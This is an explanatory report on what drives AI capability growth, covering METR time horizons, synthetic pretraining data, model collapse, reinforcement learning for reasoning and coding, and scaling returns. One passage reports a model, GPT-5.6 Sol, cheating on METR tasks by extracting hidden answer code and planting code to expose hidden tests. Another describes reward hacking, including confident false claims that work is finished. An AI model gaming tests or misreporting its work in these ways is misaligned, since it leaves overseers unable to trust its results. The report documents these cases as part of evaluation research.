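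A robust average rate also doesn't determine the shape of the curve. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four plausible growth curves to METR's data. All four fit the existing data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

### At the top of the range

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so the measurements are very uncertain for the newest models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a warning about time horizons above 16 hours. The 95% interval for that model's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a range of 2.7 doublings.

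Choices in the analysis also matter more for recent models. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry wrote that correcting a mistake in the fitting procedure had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had affected earlier ones less.

The time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on how one counts the attempts in which the model cheated. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it planted code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

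| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The lowest and highest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at the fastest rate METR has measured. METR considers none of them robust. It used OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That is a sensible way to judge one doubtful result, but a result interpreted using the trend can't also count as new evidence for it.

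Cotra had expected this problem in March 2026, when she doubted that her colleagues could create similar software tasks long enough to measure the best models through the end of the year. By then, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, though imperfectly. Both were well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

### Sudden effects from steady gains

METR's November 2026 update, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, shows no sudden jump that year. Yet in mathematics the effects of AI arrived suddenly. In mid-2025, the headline achievement was a gold-medal score in a contest for high-school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year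 was four. On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

A list of open problems leaves out everything mathematicians have already solved, so a model can improve for years, from arithmetic to olympiad questions to graduate exams, and still score zero. Once the model becomes better than people at finding some kinds of proof, many of the problems become solvable at about the same time. Like ARC-AGI-3, the list is a single hard test with nearly all its questions above the level of earlier models.

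The change is more abrupt when each attempt takes little computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them on a single day in October. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%, using an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result. With so little computing needed, a company can try thousands of problems, so even a modest rise in the chance of solving each one can yield hundreds of new theorems. Some of the suddenness came from OpenAI publishing the results all together.

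## How did synthetic data keep models improving as human text ran short?

Pretraining, the oldest technique behind the trend, runs on text, and people have written only so much of it. Researchers describe what more text is worth with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens it trains on, each about 0.8 of an English word. The other letters are constants. A bigger model shrinks only the term containing N, so if D stops growing, the loss can't fall below E + B/D^β however much compute a developer uses. The most efficient approach is to raise N and D together, so 100 times the training compute calls for about ten times the text.

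### How much human text is left

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval). The date depends partly on how much developers "overtrain" their models. Many give a small model more text than the scaling law recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of five would exhaust the stock by 2027, and Meta had already overtrained one Llama 3 model by a factor of ten.

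An earlier forecast, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), predicted that good text would run out before 2026. Two findings moved the date. Carefully filtered web pages proved as useful as books and scientific papers, which made the stock of good text about five times larger. Models could also train on the same text several times with little harm, which stretched the stock by another two to five times. Neither gain can be repeated indefinitely. The benefit of repeating text fades after about four passes, and the strictest filters discard 90% of the web data, according to *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025).

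Developers are now close to the limit of public human text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, reported that the training sets of frontier language models had grown 2.7-fold a year and that public text could run out before 2027. At that rate, a training set would grow from the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1 in 2024 to about 295 trillion three years later. Stanford's 2026 AI Index still gives a range of 2026 to 2032 for when the text will run out, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*. Leading developers rarely disclose how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them has already run out.

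### Four ways to make training text

Synthetic data is training material that AI models have written, rewritten or filtered. In the simplest method, a developer asks a model to rewrite a web page as a list of questions and answers, a table, a tutorial or a mathematics problem with a worked solution, then trains a model on both the rewrite and the original. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) gives an example in which a sentence about the military origins of a forecasting method becomes a short question with its answer. The rewrite contains no new facts, but it lets the model train on the same facts in another form.

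A second method is to generate textbook-like material from scratch, which Microsoft's phi models made well known in 2023. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which a model wrote chapters, often with exercises, on topics drawn from web pages. Both the facts and the errors in such material come from the generating model's memory.

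In distillation, a strong model's answers become training examples for a weaker one. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes how developers train large models that are too expensive to offer to the public and use their output to train smaller ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek taught small models to reason by training them on the written reasoning of its R1 model. Distillation makes an ability cheaper and spreads it to competitors, but copying a model's answers is not enough by itself to surpass that model.

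The fourth method is to generate many solutions and keep the ones that pass a check. A developer collects problems with testable answers, such as faults in a program that already has a set of tests. A model writes many attempts at each, the tests run, and only the attempts that pass go into the training set. (Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of check to adjust a model directly.)

### What a check adds

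Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time. A large sample of its answers is then 80% wrong, and training on all of them teaches it to go on being right 20% of the time. Now add a test that passes every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. The share of correct answers among those that pass is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 83%

The improvement comes from checks outside the model, such as running the program or verifying the arithmetic. If an answer has probability p of being right, a pass from a perfect test adds log₂(1/p) bits of information, or 2.3 bits when p is 0.2. The same answer adds none if unchecked, because it depends only on what the model had already learned and on chance.

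The formula also shows why the method becomes less useful on any fixed set of problems. As p approaches 1, a pass carries almost no information. If p is zero, no attempt passes. Between these extremes, more computing helps by allowing more attempts. At a success rate of 1%, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one correct answer. A developer can keep the method useful by finding harder problems as the model improves, provided that someone can check the answers.

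Rewriting has no such test, but a source document, such as a Wikipedia article, gives the model a specific subject and accurate facts to work from. When *The Jagged AI Frontier* instead asked Claude for stories about a historic event, three out of four were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria.

Artificial text that isn't based on any source does poorly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested training models on formal patterns, such as nested brackets, before ordinary text. With equal total compute, these models never predicted natural language better than models trained only on natural language, even when that meant repeating the same text.

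### How much rewritten text helps

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on textbook-style text was clearly worse. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was around 30%.

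The speed-up was probably this large partly because the web text was unfiltered and of poor quality. Other experiments have found smaller gains from rewriting when the original text is better.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found a much higher best share of synthetic data, between 60% and 80%. They generated over a trillion tokens and trained models mostly of 1.2 billion parameters, scoring them on 12 benchmarks instead of by loss. The choice of measure matters because question-and-answer text resembles the benchmark tests. Rewriting pages as tables raised the score on one reading-comprehension benchmark by almost 19 points but lowered it on a test of common sense. The best mixture therefore depends on what one wants the model to do.

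Both studies found that human text remains necessary. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, training on half human and half synthetic text beat training on synthetic text alone for all four formats. With tutorials, the average score was 14.3 for the mixture, 12.3 for synthetic text alone, and 13.8 for a good set of web text. They also found that a rewriting model with 1 billion parameters did as well as one with 27 billion. If the benefit came mainly from copying a stronger model's knowledge, the larger model should have helped more.

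Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested this more directly, and counted the cost of the rewriting:

total compute = 6ND + 4N_r × R × D

In the first experiment, one model rewrote part of the text used to train another. The share of rewritten tokens that worked best for predicting a broad range of text rose from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in the largest. Compute explains much of that rise, because rewriting adds proportionally less when the model being trained is larger. Having a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 32% of the text adds less than 2% to the compute needed to train the largest model, which has 22 billion parameters. For a model with 200 million parameters, the same rewriting would take 1.8 times as much compute as the training itself.

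The 22-billion-parameter model predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. Its average loss was 0.983, compared with 1.061 for a model of the same size trained only on human text. But a third of that improvement came from one source, a collection of computer code, while the improvement on Wikipedia was about 1%. The rewriter had been trained on far more good code than the human text contained, so the experiment mixes the effect of rewriting with that of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output.

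The second experiment largely separates them. The researchers limited the human text to 5 billion tokens and had each model learn from rewrites by another model of the same size, trained on the same text. The only outside help was 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, used as examples to teach the rewriter to follow instructions. Rewrites still beat the best result from human text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest models, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with enough compute for three passes over the human text to 71% with enough for 24. A model can evidently learn more from several versions of a text than from repeated passes over the original. However, frontier models are far larger, and nobody has published the same test at their scale.

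### Model collapse

If models learn from other models' output, errors could build up from one generation to the next. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) recounts that Shumailov and colleagues reported this effect in 2024. They trained the first model on human data, the second on the first one's output, the third on the second's, and so on. The models gradually lost information about the original data, which the researchers called model collapse.

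When each model trains only on its predecessor's output, rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 documents for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 37%, and if that happens, no later generation can recover it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines the end point of this process, "total collapse", as a model that produces the same token every time.

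The main reply is that this set-up throws the human data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared models trained only on the latest synthetic data with models trained on the human data plus all the synthetic data so far. Only the first group moved towards collapse, across a range of model sizes and designs. The paper also proves, for a simple statistical model, that the error stays below a fixed limit over any number of generations if the data accumulates.

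A rough calculation shows why keeping the old data limits the error. Suppose each generation adds one batch of data with a random error of the same size. If each batch replaces the last, the squared errors add up as 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit. If the batches accumulate, the nth batch is only 1/n of the total, so its squared error is weighted by 1/n². The squared errors then add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65.

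That is still more than 1, so avoiding collapse doesn't mean synthetic data is harmless. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, and another that accumulating data only delays it. Kang and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1% synthetic data was enough to do damage, though it used a very small model and children's stories. In their own, much larger experiments, rewritten text caused no such damage, while textbook-style text showed some of the predicted pattern. They tested only one generation, so they can't rule out slower decay over many.

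Theories of collapse mostly assume that a model's output goes into the next training set unchanged. Developers can check the output or tie it to a human source, and in the experiments that show gains, researchers do at least one of these. New human text may become harder to get, however. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) notes that regularly adding new real data prevents collapse, but that AI-written text is spreading online and is hard to tell apart from human writing. Roberts and colleagues used only web pages archived before 2023 for this reason, which works for research but gives developers no text about anything more recent.

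### Where the gains level off

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how much rewriting can add to a fixed supply of human text. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, plus up to 32 rewrites of each document. More rewrites kept improving the models, but the gain levelled off at the equivalent of 1.48 times as much human text. Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long text raised this to 1.64. Inserting explanations that connect each part of the document to the next raised it to 1.80, with less sign of levelling off.

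Yu and Xiong got more out of a small stock of text by rewriting it adaptively. Whenever their model stopped improving, they retrained the rewriter to focus on material the model hadn't yet learned. This made the text worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as training on the original repeatedly did.

These multiples are easier to judge when converted into years. If training sets would otherwise grow 2.7-fold a year, multiplying the effective stock by m covers log m / log 2.7 years of growth.

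| Method | Stock worth | Growth covered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rewriting (Kim and colleagues) | 1.48 times | 5 months |
| Rewrites joined together (Kim and colleagues) | 1.64 times | 6 months |
| Inserted explanations (Kim and colleagues) | 1.80 times | 7 months |
| Adaptive rewriting (Yu and Xiong) | 3.4 to 5.2 times | 15 to 20 months |

The results come from small models, so the months are only a rough guide. Still, each method provides a limited delay, and a better method provides a longer one. The benefit of adding more synthetic text also levels off. Roberts and colleagues cite a study in which a model generated mathematics text from web documents, and this happened at around 300 billion tokens.

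Synthetic data extended pretraining by supplementing human text. Developers were using it deliberately by 2023, when plenty of human text remained, and the best results still come from mixing the two. DatologyAI, which sells data preparation, reports in *Eating the Rainbow* that it combined more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens with 10 trillion from the web for Arcee AI's Trinity models. How much synthetic text contributed to progress at the frontier is unknown, because the leading developers don't publish their data mixtures or the results of training without synthetic text.

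Synthetic data also overlaps with later techniques. Once reinforcement learning has taught one model to reason, that model's checked solutions can go into the pretraining text of the next. This works best in mathematics and programming. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the sceptics' view that current models don't understand messier work well enough to generate realistic examples of it, and won't until they have such examples to learn from.

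## What did reasoning training and new uses of reinforcement learning add?

A program that checks a model's answers can filter text for the next training run, and it can also be used for reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem, the program scores the attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reasoning training applies this to problems such as competition mathematics, with the model writing out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 made the approach prominent in late 2024, and rivals followed within months. OpenAI disclosed little about its method, so the standard public account is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

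### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek took a model straight from pretraining and turned it into an experimental reasoning model, R1-Zero, by repeating four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. Fixed rules score each answer. In mathematics the final result must match the known one, and in programming the code must pass a set of tests. Answers also earn a reward for keeping the reasoning and the result in the right format.
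3. A formula compares each score with the average of the 16.
4. Training adjusts the model so that the above-average answers become more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

The formula in the third step is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from the rewards of the whole group. A, the "advantage", sets the direction and strength of the adjustment.

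Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, no answer differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

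The accuracy reward depends only on the final result. This training gave R1-Zero no worked solutions, and its methods of reasoning developed because they led to right answers more often. In 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised that to 86.7%.

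This training took little compute compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain the model.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and later added training on ordinary tasks such as writing.

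### More computation per answer

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, although the reward didn't depend on length. The model increasingly checked its own steps, abandoned failing approaches and tried others. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to about 65,000 tokens late in training, accuracy and answer length jumped.

A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, so an answer ten times as long uses about ten times the inference compute. Reasoning training taught models to use that extra computation. Developers could then improve accuracy either by training the model for longer or by letting it write more.

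Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 how much of the gain from reasoning training came from longer answers. In one early reasoning model, training improved accuracy somewhat at a fixed answer length, but the larger gain came from answers about 30 times as long. The training added perhaps 1% to the cost of making the model, but the longer answers multiplied the cost of using it. Part of the steep rise in benchmark scores and time horizons since 2024 therefore reflects more spending on each answer, which these measures usually don't account for.

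Training can also teach a model to reason with fewer tokens. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes training that rewards correct answers and penalises long ones. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, then lengthened its answers again and improved further.

### Coding agents trained on whole tasks

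The method used to train models on mathematics problems, which end with one answer, carries over with little change to software tasks, which can take hundreds of commands and edits. The whole series of actions counts as one attempt, and tests score the result at the end. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding company Cursor, describes a model trained this way on long, realistic programming problems. But Cursor gave the model more pretraining first, so its high scores don't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

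Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, isolated that contribution. They took Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight coding model with a trillion parameters, and gave it reinforcement learning alone on 1,700 tasks written by experts. A thousand of the tasks asked for a change to an existing code base. The reward for those was

R = g × (requested checks passed) / (all requested checks)

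where g is 1 if everything that worked before still works, and 0 otherwise. An attempt that meets 3 of 12 requirements earns 0.25. One that meets all 12 but breaks an existing feature earns nothing.

Partial credit matters because without it the model learns very little from hard tasks. The researchers used groups of eight attempts. If only complete success earns a reward, and each attempt has probability q of achieving it, the chance that all eight get the same score is q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. That is 43% when q is 10%, and 66% when q is 5%. With partial credit, the model can still learn from the better failed attempts.

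The trained model did better on all six outside benchmarks that the researchers tried:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | fixing problems in real code | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | adding features to existing code | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | hard command-line tasks | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | harder and longer command-line tasks | 1.4% | 12.1% |
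| Terminal-Bench 4 | a revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | building complete systems over several hours | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Some of these tests are small. On SWE-Marathon, the model went from solving one of the 20 tasks to solving five, and the researchers ran each benchmark only once. The three researchers all work for Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks and so benefits from a good result. But the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.004) even when counting only the benchmarks released after the training tasks had been collected, and the model can't have got those gains by memorising the tests.

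The training involved fewer than 14,000 attempts, compared with R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers. It probably worked because the original model was already close to succeeding. Half of its failed attempts on DeepSWE had passed at least 86% of the requested checks. On the tasks that it newly solved, the trained model was better at keeping track of every requirement, testing its work against the specification and preserving existing features. Its median number of steps on DeepSWE also fell from 150 to 98. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model largely had the technical knowledge already and had learned to finish work. This reliability should lengthen a time horizon considerably, because a long task gives a model many chances to miss a requirement and fail.

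### Computer use

Computer-use agents read the screen and operate ordinary programs with a mouse and keyboard. Training them is harder because their tasks don't come with a way to check the result. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SCALECUA* that a request to change a computer's settings supplies only a starting state and an instruction. Someone has to write a program that checks from the final state whether the agent succeeded.

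They gave that job to AI agents. One agent proposes a task and its checking program, a second reviews the logic, and a third tries the task on a working system to see whether the goal is reachable and the checker gives the right result. This produced more than 24,000 checkable tasks, of which nearly 3,000 were good enough for reinforcement learning. As the model improved, the system broke tasks the model had failed into smaller ones and combined tasks it had solved into harder ones. The system also mainly chose training tasks that the model completed about half the time, because a group of attempts at these tasks most often contains both successes and failures.

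The resulting model has only 9 billion parameters and completed 68.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark on which people score 72.4%. That result also reflects an earlier training stage, so it doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

Two other projects compared models before and after that stage. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives results for three sizes of model on a revised version of OSWorld. The smallest model's score rose from 76.1% to 78.9%, the middle one's from 83.3% to 85.3%, and the largest one's from 85.9% to 88.6%. A much weaker model in *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) improved from 22.16% to 26.04% on OSWorld.

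These gains of two to four points are smaller than most of those in coding. One likely reason is that the NorthCUA models had already learned to imitate complete recorded workflows that had passed a check. Even before reinforcement learning starts, such training provides part of the benefit of checking. A small gain near the top of a benchmark can also remove a sizable share of the remaining failures. The largest model's failure rate, for example, fell by about a fifth.

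### Work that no program can check

For tasks that a program can't check, such as writing a sensible research plan or a tactful letter, developers can write a list of criteria for each task, called a rubric, and have another AI model judge which ones the answer meets. The reward is the share of criteria met, much like the partial credit in coding.

The grader makes mistakes, and their effect depends on the kind. Suppose it accepts good work with probability a and bad work with probability b. If a fraction p of the attempts are good, the average reward is

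b + (a − b) × p

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, good work earns on average 0.7 more than bad work, so training still pushes the model toward good work, but with a weaker signal. This assumes that the grader's errors are random. If the grader reliably accepts one kind of bad work, such as a confident report that an unfinished task is done, training will make that kind more common, which researchers call reward hacking.

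DeepSeek saw reward hacking when it trained with AI graders. It used them to train R1 on general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. It avoided AI graders for reasoning problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes the lack of a reliable reward that works at scale as the central bottleneck in its field, and proposes using AI graders while correcting for their known error rates.

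Training on expert-written criteria has shown some success. Mehta and colleagues report that in their group's earlier work, it raised a model's score for remembering instructions over a long conversation by 22.1 points, even though the training used single exchanges. Skills can also carry over from one field to another. In another of the group's experiments, training on long office tasks that included no software engineering raised the score on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, from 20.5% to 26.3%.

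Instruction following is still easier to grade than most work that requires judgment. None of this evidence shows gains on open-ended work comparable to R1-Zero's gains in mathematics, and METR found that even the newest models were only borderline at designing evaluations.

### How the returns behave

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying what additional reinforcement learning buys. They found that a model's success rate on new problems of the same kind follows an S-curve:

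R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and A is the success rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

If B = 1, for example, the model gets 9% of its eventual gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid, and 99% at a hundred times. Going from C_mid to ten times C_mid therefore adds 41% of the total gain, while the next tenfold increase adds only about 8%.

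The curve can be used to predict the results of further training. In the largest test, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run, then extended the run to 100,000. The later results stayed close to the forecast.

The ceiling depends on the model and the training method, however. In one experiment, computing the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger models also had higher ceilings. Many other changes to the method barely moved the ceiling but let the model reach it with less compute. So when a run levels off, a developer may still be able to raise the ceiling by changing the model or the method.

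Meta reports that Muse Spark's success rates instead rose in a straight line against the logarithm of training steps, including on tasks the model hadn't seen. The two patterns may be parts of the same curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both patterns to the first 200 steps of two training runs and found that they fit almost equally well. When the runs continued to step 350, one stayed closer to the straight line, while the other, which mixed coding problems with mathematics, bent towards a ceiling. A developer in the middle of the S-curve may therefore have little warning of where it will level off.

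Even the straight part requires large increases in compute. Ord read the size of the gains from charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as far. So a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves accuracy about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute, because the square root of 10 is about 3.2. A comparison of o1 with o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning, fitted the same ratio.

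Ord also estimated that matching the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. This estimate is much less certain because it combines his ratio with separate estimates of how inference compares with pretraining. The ratio comes from a few charts, mostly about competition mathematics, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the original charts.

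Reinforcement learning can produce fast progress despite poor returns on compute if it starts from a small amount. It made up 3.75% of R1-Zero's training compute, so multiplying it by ten would have raised the total by a third. The next tenfold increase would have multiplied the total by 3.5, and the one after that by about 8. Every developer's first increases added little to total compute because reinforcement learning started as a small share. By July 2025, a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so xAI, at least, could no longer make another tenfold increase without greatly raising total compute.

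Ord's ratio measures the gain from more compute when the method stays much the same. It leaves out improvements in the tasks and the training method, which may account for much of the progress. Mehta and colleagues got their gains from a small number of attempts at well-designed tasks, and the precision fix raised a limit on performance that more compute alone could not have overcome.

Better pretraining also makes reinforcement learning more effective. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models that had seen more games started from a higher level and also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained a language model on mathematical text. The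 best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with total compute, reaching 32% for one of the small models, but starting reinforcement learning too early, on a poorly pretrained model, brought little improvement.

### New ability or better use of old ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use more reliably what it learned in pretraining. The usual test gives the model many attempts at each problem. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

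pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Yue and colleagues used this test in 2025 and found that models trained with reinforcement learning did much better on the first attempt. With enough attempts, though, the original models caught up and sometimes overtook them.

An invented example shows how that can happen. A model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems, so it scores 5% with one attempt per problem and over 99% with 100 attempts. Training raises its chance to 90% on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. It now scores 54% with one attempt but only 60% with 100. The model is now far more useful, although it can solve fewer of the problems, however many attempts it gets.

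Cheng and colleagues most often found this pattern too, with training raising accuracy on the first attempt and lowering it over 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, both scores rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This suggests that some strategies were new, but 16 answers are too few to prove it, because a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 in 44% of cases.

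Chess shows the effect of training more clearly because researchers can calculate the probability a model gives every legal move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had started below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This would explain why accuracy on the first attempt improved consistently while the score over 16 attempts often didn't.

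The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add new abilities comes from an experiment on combining skills. Yuan and colleagues first taught a model two functions, f and g, separately, without showing it any examples of f(g(x)). The model then learned the combination through reinforcement learning and could also use it in new settings.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that both sides are right, but about models with different starting points. If a model already produces complete solutions sometimes, reinforcement learning makes them more common. If it has all the separate skills but almost never combines them, training can teach the combination only if at least a few attempts succeed. If it lacks one of the skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that had mastered every separate skill failed to improve because they never produced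 a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples that combined the skills was enough for them to start improving.

This fits the advantage formula, in which a group of failures with identical scores provides no training signal. It also means that reinforcement learning on hard problems depends on other techniques to make the model capable of an occasional success. The difference between new and more reliable ability matters less to users. Few people can run an agent a thousand times on a day-long task and pick out an attempt that worked, so raising the chance of success from 1% to 90% lets them use the agent for tasks they couldn't rely on it to do before.

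### Two forecasts and what followed

Developers had scaled up reinforcement learning by August 2025, but Greenblatt noted that this had not been followed by the very large jump in capability one might expect from a single large breakthrough. He thought that year's faster growth might have been a one-time bump from o3, followed by a return to nearly the historical rate. He expected METR's time horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years or so, reaching two working weeks around the start of 2028.

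Progress was faster than Greenblatt forecast. At 170 days per doubling, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would have grown to about 15.5 hours by 20 November 2026, when METR published its update. METR instead put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a 40-hour working week, roughly two and a half times as long. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach two working weeks in about March 2027. The forecast could still be right only if the estimated human times behind the Astra figure were far too high. Greenblatt was right that there would be no very large jump, and the later gains also came over a series of models, but he wrongly expected steady progress to be slower.

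An analysis on the forum LessWrong in early 2026 estimated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributed the difference mainly to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning from a small base. Once that training took up a sizeable share of compute, it could no longer grow faster than total compute. The author's best guess was that the time horizon's growth would slow in 2026 and return to one doubling every seven months by the end of that year or in 2027.

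METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no such slowdown, and it is almost exactly the rate that would fade, according to the analysis. The length of the horizon is weaker evidence than the rate, because if growth had slowed evenly from a 3.5-month to a seven-month doubling time over the year, the horizon would still have risen from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to about 32 hours, not far below the 40 hours METR estimated. METR's estimates are too rough to rule out a slowdown that had only just begun, and the forecast for 2027 is still open.

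The forecast's reasoning could also be right even if its date was wrong. Larger reinforcement learning runs may already be contributing less, while better tasks, stronger pretrained models and AI's growing role in research make up the difference. Developers rarely disclose how they divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't measure how much each contributed to the 2026 trend.

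## How can separate techniques that each level off combine into an exponential?

Rewritten text and reinforcement learning both bring smaller and smaller gains as developers push them further, yet the time horizon has kept growing exponentially. The usual explanation is that new techniques take over as old ones level off. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this claim about technology in general. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critical history of such predictions, he accepted that each technology levels off in an S-curve, but argued that each builds on the ones before it and that the resulting "cascade of S-curves" grows exponentially. Mathematically, a cascade can grow exponentially, but only under certain conditions.

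### When gains multiply, their logarithms add

If three techniques each multiply capability by 8, together they multiply it by 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. In doublings, that is 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. In general, if the techniques multiply a starting horizon h₀ by m₁, m₂ and so on, then

log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + log₂ m₁ + log₂ m₂ + …

If new techniques arrive at regular intervals and each multiplies the horizon by the same factor, the horizon rises in equal steps on a logarithmic chart. If each technique instead added a fixed number of minutes, growth would be linear and the doubling time would keep getting longer.

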